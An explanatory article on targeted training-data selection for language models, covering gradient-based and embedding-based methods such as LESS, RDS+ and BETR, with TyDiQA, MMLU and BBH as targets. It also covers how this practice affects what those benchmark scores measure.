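# Selecting training data to match benchmark examples: TyDiQA, MMLU and BBH as targets, and what this does to their scores

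## How examples from TyDiQA, MMLU and BBH came to steer data selection

Targeted selection is a way of choosing training data to improve a language model at a particular task. It starts from a large collection of possible training examples, called the candidate pool, and a few examples of the task, called the query set. The researcher measures how close each candidate is to the query set, then trains the model on the closest ones, up to a fixed number called the budget. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) use these terms in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* and describe the query set as a proxy for the full task, which is unavailable during selection.

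The query set usually comes from a benchmark, a public set of questions with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Researchers train a model on the selected data and then report its score on other questions from the same benchmark, the test set. For comparison, they may train a second model on the same amount of data drawn at random from the pool (a random baseline), or score the original model before any such training (a base-model baseline). TyDiQA, MMLU and BBH became the standard targets after researchers at Princeton University and the University of Washington published the selection method LESS in 2024, though none of the three was created to guide the choice of training data.

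During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text from books and websites. Instruction tuning then trains it further on pairs of instructions and responses, so that it answers requests instead of merely continuing the text. A pretrained model can also attempt a task without further training through few-shot prompting, in which the user puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the question. These examples don't change the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

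Machine learning datasets traditionally have three parts: a training split that the model learns from, a validation split that developers use to settle choices such as how long to train, and a test split that they save for the final score. Developers keep these separate because a model can memorise questions it has seen, and a good score on those is weak evidence of how well it will answer new ones.

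### Three tests of different skills

*TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) tests question answering in eleven languages that differ widely in grammar, including Arabic, Finnish, Kiswahili and Telugu. Annotators read the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and wrote a question that interested them and that the snippet did not answer. A Google search then supplied an article in the same language. Annotators marked the passage that answered the question, if there was one, and the shortest stretch of text that would do as an answer. For the English question "What are the types of matter?", the answer is the phrase "solid, liquid, gas, and plasma" in a paragraph about states of matter. Because the question writers had not seen the answers, their questions share few words with the passages, and simple word matching works poorly.

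Research on data selection uses the gold-passage version of TyDiQA, a simplified form in which every question has an answer and the model receives only the passage that contains it. Clark and colleagues left Thai and Japanese out of this version because they are written without spaces between words, which breaks some existing software, so nine languages remain. The usual score is F1, which combines precision and recall and gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps the reference.

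MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected them from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. One high-school mathematics question is "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?", with the choices 75, 76, 22 and 23; the correct answer is 76. The model's answer is the letter from A to D that it rates most probable as the next token. Random guessing yields 25%. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, reached 43.9% in 2020, compared with Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate of about 90% for human experts.

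Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately gave MMLU no large training split because they wanted to measure knowledge that a model had acquired in pretraining. They provided five development questions per subject for use in prompts, 1,540 validation questions and 14,079 test questions. Omitting a training set also appealed to them because a model that never trains on a dataset cannot learn to exploit its accidental cues.

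BBH, short for BIG-Bench Hard, is a subset of BIG-bench, which has 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Mirac Suzgun and colleagues selected the subset in 2022, using criteria that *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists. They dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, with fewer than 103 examples, without scores from human raters, or with answers that couldn't be graded by multiple choice or exact matching. Then they dropped every task on which the best model reported at the time beat the average human rater, which left 23 tasks.

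One of BBH's tasks, logical deduction, requires the model to reason about the relations among several objects. For example, an item might say that the red book is to the left of the green one and the blue book is to the left of the red one, then ask which book is leftmost. BBH also comes with worked solutions that show the reasoning before the answer. For chain-of-thought prompting on BBH, evaluators put three solved examples from the same task into the prompt, as *Chain of Code* (2023) describes, and the model then tends to write out its own steps. The grader compares only the final answer with the reference, so a model can get an item right by using a shortcut. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) notes that in BBH's geometric shapes task, three drawing commands of one type always mean a triangle, and eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers.

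Researchers disagree about whether BBH has 23 or 27 tasks. *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025) traces the confusion to a copy of the dataset that splits logical deduction and object tracking into separate tasks by number of objects, such as three or five. The usual total of 6,511 questions fits only the list of 27, because 23 tasks with at most 250 questions each could not exceed 5,750.

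### From unseen tasks to unseen questions

In October 2022 Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google published Flan-PaLM, a version of the company's PaLM model instruction-tuned on some 1,800 tasks. They wanted the model to follow instructions for tasks it had not been trained on, so they needed to test it on tasks missing from the training data. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) documents the same training data and lists MMLU and BBH as "Held-Out" tasks. The team excluded both benchmarks entirely, and before training it removed the MMLU tasks included in Super-Natural Instructions, one of the source collections.

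Removing a whole benchmark from the training data prevents contamination, the presence of test items or close versions of them, as far as developers can find them. It also means the model doesn't train on the benchmark's other questions. The remaining data can still share the benchmark's skill, subject or answer format, which is called task overlap. For example, the Flan data still included ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren that resembles parts of MMLU.

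Longpre and colleagues also tested their models on validation questions from eight "Held-In" tasks, which the models had trained on. As the number of training tasks grew, held-in scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then slipped. For every model size except the smallest, scores on held-out tasks, which the models had not trained on, kept rising until the mixture contained all 1,836 tasks. A developer who watched only the held-in scores would therefore have stopped adding tasks far too early.

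Other Google researchers applied the same strict rule. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 datasets. To test it on unseen tasks, they used eleven that were not among those 22 datasets or the 1,800 or so instruction-tuning tasks.

TyDiQA was already in use alongside MMLU and BBH at this point. *QAmeleon* (Agrawal, Alberti and colleagues, 2022) quotes a TyDiQA score of 68.3 from the paper by Chung and colleagues, for a Flan model with 540 billion parameters and one solved example in the prompt. The three benchmarks then became part of a common test suite for openly available models. *How Far Can Camels Go* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), which also introduced the Tülu models, used MMLU to test factual knowledge, BBH and a set of school mathematics problems to test reasoning, and TyDiQA to test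 multilingual ability. It also tested coding, safety and open-ended requests. Its prompts contained up to five examples for MMLU, three for BBH and one for TyDiQA, and LESS later used the same numbers.

Wang and colleagues trained models on twelve instruction datasets, one at a time and in mixtures, and found that no dataset was best at everything. A LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters scored 43.2 on TyDiQA before instruction tuning. Training on Super-Natural Instructions raised this to 50.2, while training on GPT4-Alpaca, a set of responses written by GPT-4, lowered it to 23.5. But training on Super-Natural Instructions also lowered the model's score on BBH with chain-of-thought prompts from 39.3 to 4.5.

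Some of these swings probably reflect the form of the answer more than the model's ability. The 7-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained on Super-Natural Instructions, whose responses are short, scored 37.4 on BBH when it answered directly and 3.3 when it had to reason in writing first. Still, the choice of instruction data could greatly raise or lower a benchmark score. Wang and colleagues selected whole datasets by hand for their own mixtures, combining what they considered the best human-written ones with some data generated by GPT models.

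### What LESS holds out

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, automated the choice and applied it to individual examples. Their candidate pool consists of about 270,000 examples from four of the datasets that Wang and colleagues had used. LESS estimates how much training on each one would reduce the model's error on the query examples, a small set that specifies the target, and in the standard set-up it keeps the top 5%. Their less technical account, Princeton University's *Using LESS Data to Tune Models*, contrasts selecting for relevance to the target with choosing a small subset that represents the whole pool. TyDiQA, MMLU and BBH each represent a particular skill that a user needs but has little data for.

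| Benchmark | Query examples in LESS | Test questions in LESS | What the benchmark provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 285 (5 for each of 57 subjects) | 18,721 | 285 development, 1,540 validation and 14,079 test questions |
| TyDiQA | 9 (1 for each of 9 languages) | 1,713 | 49,881 training and 5,077 evaluation questions (gold-passage version) |
| BBH | 69 (3 for each of 23 tasks) | 920 | 6,511 test questions, plus 3 worked examples per task |

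The test sets in the table do not match the official ones. For TyDiQA the reason is probably sampling. Agrawal and colleagues count 113 evaluation questions in Bengali and at least 276 in each of the other eight languages, so a limit of 200 per language would give 8 × 200 + 113 = 1,713, the figure in LESS. Xia and colleagues write of nine languages in their main text but eleven in their appendix on evaluation. Nine fits this calculation and the gold-passage version, while eleven is the number in the full dataset. For BBH, 920 comes to 40 questions for each of 23 tasks, about a seventh of the benchmark, although Xia and colleagues also describe BBH as a collection of 27 tasks.

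The MMLU figure of 18,721 test questions is harder to explain, because it is larger than the whole benchmark, including the development and validation questions. A reporting error seems more likely than a different test, because Xia and colleagues describe the same 57 subjects and follow the evaluation procedure of Wang and colleagues, who ran the official MMLU script.

Xia and colleagues call their query examples "validation" data. For MMLU, these are the benchmark's 285 few-shot examples, the five solved questions per subject that normally go into the prompt, not its official validation set of 1,540 questions. The nine TyDiQA examples and 69 BBH examples are also their benchmarks' few-shot examples. LESS uses all of these examples to select training data, to prompt the model at test time, and to help choose which saved version of the model to evaluate.

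Xia and colleagues also report results on what they call a held-out test set, but they use the term more narrowly. Flan-PaLM's held-out benchmarks were kept out of training entirely, whereas LESS keeps out the test questions but uses other examples of the target task to select the training data. Xia and colleagues did preserve part of the older separation by choosing a pool with no obvious in-domain data for the three benchmarks.

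Selecting training data to match a benchmark matters more for some benchmarks than for others. Clark and colleagues released TyDiQA with 166,916 training examples, so they expected developers to train on the task and test on new questions from it. Two years before LESS, Agrawal and colleagues used five TyDiQA examples per language to adapt a large model, which then generated new questions and answers. A smaller model trained on that output matched the reference answer exactly 70.2% of the time, against 66.5% for direct training on the few examples. MMLU's makers, however, meant it to measure what a model had learned in pretraining, and a score no longer measures that once developers have selected training data to resemble MMLU. BBH is more like MMLU, since it too came without a large training set.

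Later researchers reused this setup, sometimes down to its details. *ProDS* (2025), another selection method, uses five examples per MMLU subject, one per TyDiQA language and three per BBH task, explicitly to match LESS. Its description of BBH also repeats both the 27 and the 23. Nayak and colleagues, who criticize much work in the field, keep TyDiQA and BBH as targets, replace MMLU with its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and add coding and mathematics tests.

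The same benchmark is now both the target of data selection and the measure of its success. This may be no problem for someone who needs a model to find answers in Bengali documents, since a higher score on new questions means that the selection worked. It becomes a problem when people still treat the TyDiQA score as a rough measure of general multilingual ability, as Wang and colleagues could earlier. A model trained on the data that best fits nine TyDiQA examples may have become better at handling other languages, or better at copying a short phrase out of a passage, and its TyDiQA score will rise in either case.

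## How training data is scored against benchmark examples

Ideally, the training data selected to match nine TyDiQA examples would be the subset of exactly B examples from the candidate pool that gives a model trained on it the lowest expected loss on the target task. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the reference response, and it falls as the model assigns higher probability to the response's tokens.

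With a query set of M examples standing in for the task, Nayak and colleagues look for the subset S of size B that minimises

(1/M) Σⱼ L(qⱼ; θ(S))

where L is the loss, qⱼ is the j-th query example and θ(S) stands for the model's parameters after training on S. An exact solution would require training a new model on every possible subset. The budget in LESS comes to 13,533 examples, and the number of ways to choose that many from a pool of about 270,000 has more than 23,000 digits.

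Practical methods instead select training examples by their closeness to the query examples. Nayak and colleagues divide these methods into two parts, a representation and a selection rule. The representation turns each example into a vector, a list of numbers, so that a computer can measure how close two examples are. The selection rule uses these measurements to choose which examples fill the budget. Most of the work in LESS goes into the representation, which uses gradients.

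### Predicting the effect of one training step

A gradient is a vector with one entry per model parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter increases. Xia and colleagues use gradients to estimate how much the loss on a query example q changes if the model trains on a single candidate z for one step. If the step is small, the loss behaves almost like a straight line, and the first-order Taylor expansion gives

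L(q; θ′) ≈ L(q; θ) + ∇L(q; θ) · (θ′ − θ)

Here θ and θ′ are the parameters before and after the step, ∇L is the gradient, and the dot is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training procedure, a step on z moves the parameters against z's gradient by an amount that the learning rate η controls, so θ′ − θ = −η ∇L(z; θ). Substituting this into the expansion gives

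L(q; θ′) − L(q; θ) ≈ −η ∇L(q; θ) · ∇L(z; θ)

The loss on q therefore falls furthest when the two gradients have a large positive inner product, which means that parameter changes that help with z also help with q. If the inner product is negative, training on z should make the model worse at q. The formula doesn't require z and q to share a language, a topic or any words. Garima Pruthi and colleagues used the same approximation in 2020 to find mislabelled training examples.

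However, developers usually tune language models with Adam rather than plain SGD. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, m, and of their squares, v. Its update for each parameter is roughly −η m/√v, so the effect of training on z depends on earlier gradients. Xia and colleagues therefore replace z's gradient with its Adam update, Γ(z), but leave the query gradient unchanged because the model does not train on q.

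This correction seems to matter less than its role in the method suggests. When the whole pool was used for the preparatory training, selection with the Adam formula gave an average score of 50.5 across the three benchmarks, compared with 49.7 for the SGD formula. The SGD formula scored slightly higher on TyDiQA.

Training takes many steps, so LESS adds up the estimated effects at several points in training. The gradients at those points depend on the model's parameters, which in turn depend on training data that the researchers have yet to select. Xia and colleagues therefore start with warm-up training on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs, or passes through the data. They save a checkpoint after each epoch and compute all gradients at these four checkpoints. When they took gradients from the untrained base model instead, the average score was 46.2, compared with 49.3 for the standard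 warm-up and 46.0 for the random baseline. That run had to use the SGD formula because the base model has no saved Adam averages, but this probably doesn't explain most of the drop, since the gap between the two formulas is small.

### Why LESS compares directions instead of sizes

The raw inner product also favours short answers. LESS averages an example's gradient over the tokens of its response, and this average tends to be larger for short responses. This may be because random variation among the token gradients cancels out over a long response. Xia and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because the tokens in a text are not independent.

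Suppose a model has only two parameters and the query gradient is (1, 0). A candidate with a short response has an update vector of (3, 3), and one with a long response has (2, 0). Their inner products with the query gradient are 3 and 2, so the short candidate ranks first, even though half of its effect is in an unrelated direction. Cosine similarity divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors, so it compares only their directions. It is 0.71 for the short candidate and 1 for the long one, so the long one now ranks first.

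With real data, the examples selected for BBH by raw inner product averaged 19.0 tokens, compared with 105.4 for random examples. Cosine similarity raised the average to 101.2. BBH answers contain written reasoning, so a model trained only on very short responses would get little practice writing it. For MMLU, where the answer is one letter, the selected examples averaged only 15.1 tokens even with cosine similarity.

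The complete score of candidate z for query example q is

score(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(∇L(q; θᵢ), Γ(z; θᵢ))

where θᵢ is the i-th warm-up checkpoint and ηᵢ is the average learning rate during that epoch. The learning rate changes within an epoch, and the average prevents a candidate from scoring higher merely because it would have come up at a moment when the rate was high.

### From billions of numbers to 8,192

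The gradient of a model with 7 billion parameters has 7 billion entries, too many to store for every candidate at four checkpoints. LESS shrinks the gradient in two stages. The first is LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains only small matrices added to it. For Llama-2-7B, the main model in the experiments, this leaves 135 million trainable parameters, 1.95% of the original number.

The second stage is random projection. LESS multiplies each gradient by a fixed random matrix whose entries are all +1 or −1, so each output number is a sum of all the gradient's entries with random signs. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that 8,192 such sums roughly preserve the angles between gradients. The projected vectors for the whole pool take up 17.7 gigabytes.

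Computing these vectors took 48 hours on one A100, a processor common in AI research. This step does not involve the benchmark, so a laboratory can store the vectors and reuse them for other targets. Scoring them against a new query set takes less than a minute, so switching the target from TyDiQA to MMLU takes almost no computation beyond the final training run.

LESS then averages the gradients of the query examples within each subtask, such as an MMLU subject or a BBH task. It scores each candidate against every subtask and uses the highest score as the final one. Xia and colleagues wanted to keep any example that could help with even one subtask. The 5% of candidates with the highest final scores become the training set, either for the model that computed the gradients or for a different one. In one arrangement, gradients from Llama-2-7B are used to select data for a larger or unrelated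 model.

### Comparing words and hidden states

Other representations avoid gradients and take much less compute. BM25, a formula from search engines, scores a candidate by the words it shares with the query, giving rarer words more weight. Xia and colleagues compared the methods on one Bengali question from TyDiQA. BM25's top choice was also in Bengali, but its task was to restore masked text. LESS selected an English example whose task was to answer a question from a given passage, as in TyDiQA. This is a single hand-picked case, though it fits how the two scores work.

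DSIR (data selection with importance resampling) also works from words, but it tries to match the target's overall distribution. *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (2023) introduced it, mainly for choosing pretraining text. DSIR uses a hash function to assign each word and each pair of neighbouring words in a document to one of 10,000 buckets, then counts how many fall in each. *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance* (2025) gives the example "I love Montreal.", which contains three words and two pairs. In its illustration, the words go to buckets 0, 2 and 3 and both pairs happen to go to bucket 4, so the document's vector of counts starts 1, 0, 1, 1, 2.

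DSIR next estimates how common each bucket is in the target data and in the pool. For each word and word pair in a document, it divides the bucket's target frequency by its pool frequency, then multiplies these ratios together to get the document's weight. A word that is twice as common in the target as in the pool doubles the weight. *DsDm* (2024) explains that DSIR then samples documents without replacement according to these weights instead of taking the highest-weighted ones. This keeps some variety in the selection.

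Multiplying the ratios tends to give longer documents lower weights, because most words in an ordinary document are less common in the target than in the pool. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) points out this bias towards short documents in DSIR and tests a version that averages the log-ratios over the document instead of summing them. It also proposes its own word-based filter, whose objective amounts to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the word distributions of the training corpus and the benchmark.

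Xia and colleagues saw the same preference for short text when they ran DSIR as a baseline for LESS. They also point out that DSIR needs enough target text to estimate 10,000 frequencies. Its developers used the entire ChemProt dataset as the target in a speed test, but the TyDiQA query set has only nine examples, which leave most buckets empty. A poor DSIR result on TyDiQA is therefore weak evidence against word matching with larger targets.

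A third kind of representation comes from the model's hidden states, the vectors that it computes for each token as it processes a text. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, developed a method of this kind, RDS+. It represents each example by a weighted average of the final layer's hidden states, in which token i of a text with L tokens has the weight

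wᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + L)

In a text of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens count for more because the model processes text from left to right, so the first token's state contains no information about what follows. An earlier version, which Xia and colleagues used as a baseline, took only the last token's state.

Ivison and colleagues tested these choices on seven tasks with a budget of 10,000 examples. RDS+ averaged 46.4, against 45.8 for an unweighted average and 45.4 for the last token alone. Representing only the response gave 45.1, while representing only the prompt gave 43.2. It is surprising that the response did better than the prompt, because in multiple-choice data the response may be a single letter. This suggests that RDS+ relies heavily on the form of the answer, although using the whole example gave the best results.

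RDS+ needs only a forward pass, in which the model processes the text once. LESS also needs a backward pass to compute gradients, and it runs both passes at several checkpoints. By Ivison and colleagues' formulas, which assume three checkpoints, processing the pool takes 4.5 times as much computation with LESS as with RDS+. They did not have enough compute to run LESS on their full pool of 5.8 million examples.

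### Choosing from the scores

Two methods can use the same vectors and still select different data. LESS ranks candidates by their highest similarity to any subtask, a rule that Nayak and colleagues call "doubly greedy". Ivison and colleagues use round-robin selection, which cycles through the query examples and picks each one's closest remaining candidate until the selection budget is reached.

To see the difference, suppose a benchmark has two subtasks with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the pool contains three candidates. The candidates' vectors all have lengths very close to 1, so their cosine similarities to the subtasks are approximately their coordinates.

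| Candidate | Similarity to subtask 1 | Similarity to subtask 2 | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| B (0.88, 0.47) | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| C (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With a budget of two, the maximum rule selects A and B, which both mainly serve subtask 1. The best selected match for subtask 2 is then B, with a similarity of 0.47, although C matches it much better. Round-robin selects A for subtask 1 and C for subtask 2.

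The maximum rule can thus select most of the data for subtasks whose similarities happen to be high. Nayak and colleagues suspect that this is why it usually did worse than the alternatives in their experiments with LESS vectors. Benchmarks such as BBH average scores across tasks, so extra training data for a few tasks does little for the overall score if the other tasks get too little.

Round-robin also has weaknesses. It selects training data for every query example, even if nothing in the pool resembles it, and it gives each example great influence when the query set is small. With a budget of 10,000, each of the nine TyDiQA examples determines about 1,100 training examples, so an unusual question in one language could fill a ninth of the training set with unsuitable data.

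The same issue arises when researchers select one training set for several benchmarks. Ivison and colleagues scored each candidate for each benchmark by its highest similarity to any of that benchmark's query examples, then took the top-scoring candidates for each benchmark in turn. When they instead averaged each candidate's scores across benchmarks, the result fell from 50.9 to 47.9. Similarities to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were consistently higher than those to AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests, so averaging probably favoured mathematics data at the expense of other data.

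Neither rule accounts for near-duplicates. If the pool contains ten copies of a good example with trivial differences, all ten score equally well, though the tenth adds little. Xia and colleagues list this among the limitations of LESS, whose formula estimates the effect of each candidate separately and assumes the effects add up.

*TSDS* (2024) addresses duplicates with optimal transport, a mathematical theory of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. The method gives each of the M query examples an equal weight of 1/M and distributes that weight among the candidates. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) writes the objective as

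minimise (α/C) Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ + (1 − α) G(γ), where Σⱼ γᵢⱼ = 1/M for every query example i

Here γᵢⱼ is the weight from query example i to candidate j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and C is a scaling constant. The first term favours candidates close to the query examples, and on its own it would put all the weight on the nearest ones. G, in the second term, penalises this concentration, and α sets the balance between the two terms. G also accounts for how crowded each candidate's surroundings are, so a cluster of near-duplicates shares roughly the weight that one distinct example would receive. The method then samples each candidate with probability equal to its total weight.

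Optimal transport is a selection rule, so it can work with any representation. For instruction tuning, TSDS used it with gradients from LESS. Nayak and colleagues add a variant, unbalanced optimal transport, which can leave some weight undistributed in exchange for a penalty. It can then give little weight to a query example that has no good match, which round-robin cannot do.

Published comparisons are hard to interpret because the methods can differ in both their vectors and their selection rules. The original LESS combines gradients with the maximum rule, TSDS combines gradients with optimal transport, and RDS+ combines hidden states with round-robin selection. The studies also used different pools and budgets, so a higher score for one method could come from its vectors, its selection rule or its data.

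### Ranking web pages by benchmark examples

Computing a gradient for every candidate is feasible for 270,000 instructions but hardly feasible for a web crawl with billions of documents. For this scale, researchers at Apple developed benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), a method that needs less compute, in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). Its targets include MMLU and nine other common benchmarks, and its query set has over 14,000 examples, many more than the query sets in LESS.

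The researchers first draw a sample of 10 million documents, less than 0.1% of the pool. An embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together, converts these documents and the benchmark examples into vectors. For each benchmark example, BETR ranks all 10 million documents by similarity. A document's score is its best rank for any example. To reach the top tenth of the sample, a document had to rank in about the top 200 places, or the closest 0.002%, for at least one benchmark example. Even these documents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to that example, so most were only loosely related to it.

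The final step extends this ranking to the whole pool. The researchers train FastText, a simple and fast text classifier, to tell the top tenth of the sample from the rest. They then run it on every document and keep the highest-scoring ones, up to 10% of the pool's tokens.

The Apple team tried skipping the ranking and training a classifier to tell benchmark examples from web pages. This classifier was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 75.6% for BETR's, but models trained on the documents it selected averaged 59.7 on the ten benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for BETR. The researchers suggest that BETR's classifier learns more useful features because it has to make a harder distinction. A quiz question looks so different from an ordinary web page that a classifier can separate them without learning which pages would help a model answer the question.

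Two other tests concern how to combine the benchmark examples. Comparing documents with each example separately gave an average of 62.2. Merging each benchmark into one average vector lowered this to 59.5, and merging all benchmarks into one lowered it to 58.3. Scoring a document by its best rank gave 62.2, while scoring it by its average rank gave 58.2. A document that is very useful for a few questions therefore seems to help more than one vaguely related to many.

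This is consistent with the poor record of the maximum rule in LESS, because BETR takes the best rank, whereas LESS takes the highest similarity. In the example with three candidates, A ranks first for subtask 1 and C ranks first for subtask 2, while B ranks second for both. Selection by best rank therefore takes A and C, just as round-robin does. Only one candidate can rank first for each query example, so query examples with generally high similarities cannot dominate the selection.

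### Cheaper gradients and different reference models

Several methods from 2026 keep the idea behind LESS but avoid most of its cost. Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, compute gradients only for the model's output layer, the matrix W that converts the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For a response with tokens numbered t, the gradient is

Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ

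where hₜ is the hidden state, pₜ contains the model's predicted probabilities, and eₜ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 everywhere else. A forward pass already produces hₜ and pₜ, so no backward pass is necessary. RDS+ also uses the hidden state, but this formula combines it with the model's error at each token and so retains some information about what the model still has to learn.

LESSER needs 9.7 times less computation than LESS to produce its vectors. The estimated time for a pool of about 197,000 examples on one A100 falls from 56.2 hours to 3.2 hours. Part of the saving comes from using the base model instead of four warm-up checkpoints, but LESSER is still 4.4 times faster than LESS with a single checkpoint.

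LESS and LESSER mostly choose different examples. When each selected 5,000 for Llama-2-7B, they shared roughly 360. Zhang and colleagues then compared the combined gradients of whole training batches, after subtracting the part that random batches have in common. Batches from LESS and LESSER had a median similarity of 0.29, compared with 0.53 for two different batches from LESS and 0.03 for batches from RDS+ and LESS. Quite different sets of examples can thus push a model in similar directions, so an example's rank is little evidence of whether it is indispensable.

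Jain, Sasoglu and Montanari (2026) use another shortcut in the basic formula in *Train on Validation (ToV)*. The inner product of two gradients is the same in either order, so a step on z improves q about as much as a step on q improves z. They therefore train a model briefly on the query set and check which pool examples it now predicts differently. This requires only the loss of each candidate before and after training, with no gradients for individual examples.

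In their main version, Jain and colleagues first train on a small random part of the pool. After each epoch, they train a copy of the model on the query set at a tenth of the usual learning rate and record how much its predictions change on the remaining candidates. The low rate keeps the step small enough for the first-order approximation to hold. Short examples again cause trouble, because a score averaged over few tokens varies more and is more often extreme. They therefore sort candidates into ten groups by length and select the same number from each. In their main experiments, they also fill half of the budget with random examples to keep the data varied.

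Their query sets contained 1,024 examples, over a hundred times as many as the TyDiQA query set in LESS. They also judged success mainly by loss on new examples from the target dataset, which can fall without a matching rise in benchmark accuracy. Their experiments therefore don't show how well the method works with a handful of benchmark questions.

Both LESS and ToV still begin by training on a random part of the pool, called the warm-up set, and the choice of that set can matter a great deal. In *Let the Target Select for Itself*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) ran LESS with six different warm-up sets and kept everything else the same. Any two of the resulting lists of top 500 candidates shared between 7.0% and 67.4% of their examples, and the trained models' TyDiQA scores ranged from 57.35 to 62.57.

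Their alternative, Target-Aligned Candidate Selection (TACS), removes the pool from this step and warms up the model on the target examples alone. A candidate's score is then the share of its loss that disappears along the way:

s(z) = [L(z; θ₁) − L(z; θ_T)] / L(z; θ₁)

Here θ₁ is the first saved checkpoint and θ_T is the last. A candidate whose loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5 scores 0.25. TACS starts from the first checkpoint instead of the base model because the earliest training may mostly teach the model the answer format. TACS can also reuse one warm-up for any number of candidate pools, and it used 69% fewer GPU-hours for selection than LESS.

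A model trained on so few examples may memorise them instead of learning the skill they represent. Yang and colleagues train only LoRA's small matrices during the warm-up, and use part of the target data to choose the warm-up's length and learning rate. They look for settings where training on some target examples moves the model in a direction that helps more with the other target examples than with instructions in general. This check can detect memorisation of individual examples, but not a peculiarity that all the available examples share.

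## Three views of selecting data for a benchmark

Researchers largely agree on how targeted selection works but disagree about its worth. Some regard a few benchmark examples as a practical way to specify the skill a developer wants. Others doubt that the method reliably beats simpler ones. Still others accept that it raises scores, but argue that a benchmark used to select training data is no longer a fair sample of a model's ability. These views can overlap. The Apple researchers who developed BETR, for example, defend benchmark targeting but also warn about its effect on benchmarks.

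### A few examples in place of a definition

Xia and colleagues consider a developer who needs a model to do one kind of task well but has too little data of that kind to train on. General instruction data is plentiful, but training on all of it can hold the skill back. They cite Wang and colleagues' finding that a model trained on a mixture of datasets can do worse than one trained on only part of it. But the developer can usually write a few examples of the task and use them to choose which part of the mixture to train on.

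The alternative is to select data by a rule of thumb, such as preferring long responses or text on the right topic. Every such rule rests on a guess about what helps a model learn. LESS's developers at Princeton University say they wanted to avoid "heuristic definitions of useful data", so they used loss on the target examples as the criterion instead. In the Bengali case described earlier, a rule that favoured Bengali text would have passed over the English reading exercise that LESS selected.

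The query set has too few examples to train a model well. When Xia and colleagues trained a model directly on it, the model's performance fell sharply. Researchers instead use the query set to select thousands of other examples that fit it, and the model learns from those.

Defenders can also argue that selecting data this way is not cheating on the test. Developers have long used validation data to choose a learning rate or decide when to stop training. These choices also raise the score on the task, and other researchers accept them as long as the test questions play no part. Choosing training data can be seen as another such decision. LESS has no access to the questions on which Xia and colleagues test the model, so it cannot tailor the selection to them individually. A higher score is therefore good evidence that the model has become better at questions of this type.

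The comparison with a validation set is also weaker because a learning rate that works well for TyDiQA will probably suit many other tasks, but a training set chosen for TyDiQA may suit few.

### Hidden and explicit targets

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* argues more broadly that every method of data selection has a target, whether or not its developers name one. There is no sensible way to rank a mathematical proof, a poem and a news article by quality without knowing what the model should learn to do, yet developers who filter web text for pretraining often say that they are selecting for quality. In practice, they check a filter by training a model on the text it keeps and looking at the model's benchmark scores, and they change the filter if the scores are disappointing.

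The Apple team's example is the filter from DCLM (DataComp for Language Models), a 2024 project by Jeffrey Li and colleagues that compared ways of selecting web text. The filter is a FastText classifier trained to distinguish a set of positive examples from ordinary web pages. It scores every page by its resemblance to the positive examples, which come from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of instruction data. Neither source is a benchmark, but the DCLM team chose this pair by trying hand-picked candidates and comparing the benchmark results. If another pair had produced better scores, the team would presumably have used that pair to define high-quality text.

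This is hidden targeting, in which developers repeatedly adjust the data in response to benchmark results. In explicit targeting, the developer states which benchmark examples guide the selection. Hidden targeting can also occur when developers decide how to mix data, as well as when they filter it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) note in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 used extensive benchmark tests to choose their pretraining data mixtures.

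If a target is unavoidable, stating it lets other researchers criticise it. For example, they can see that BETR's ten benchmarks include no test of programming. An explicit target also makes it easier to keep the examples used for selection separate from those used for testing. The Apple team took its query examples from the benchmarks' training splits. Lambada has only a test set, so the team used a third of it for selection and the rest for testing. The team also took equal numbers of examples from each benchmark so that the largest would not dominate.

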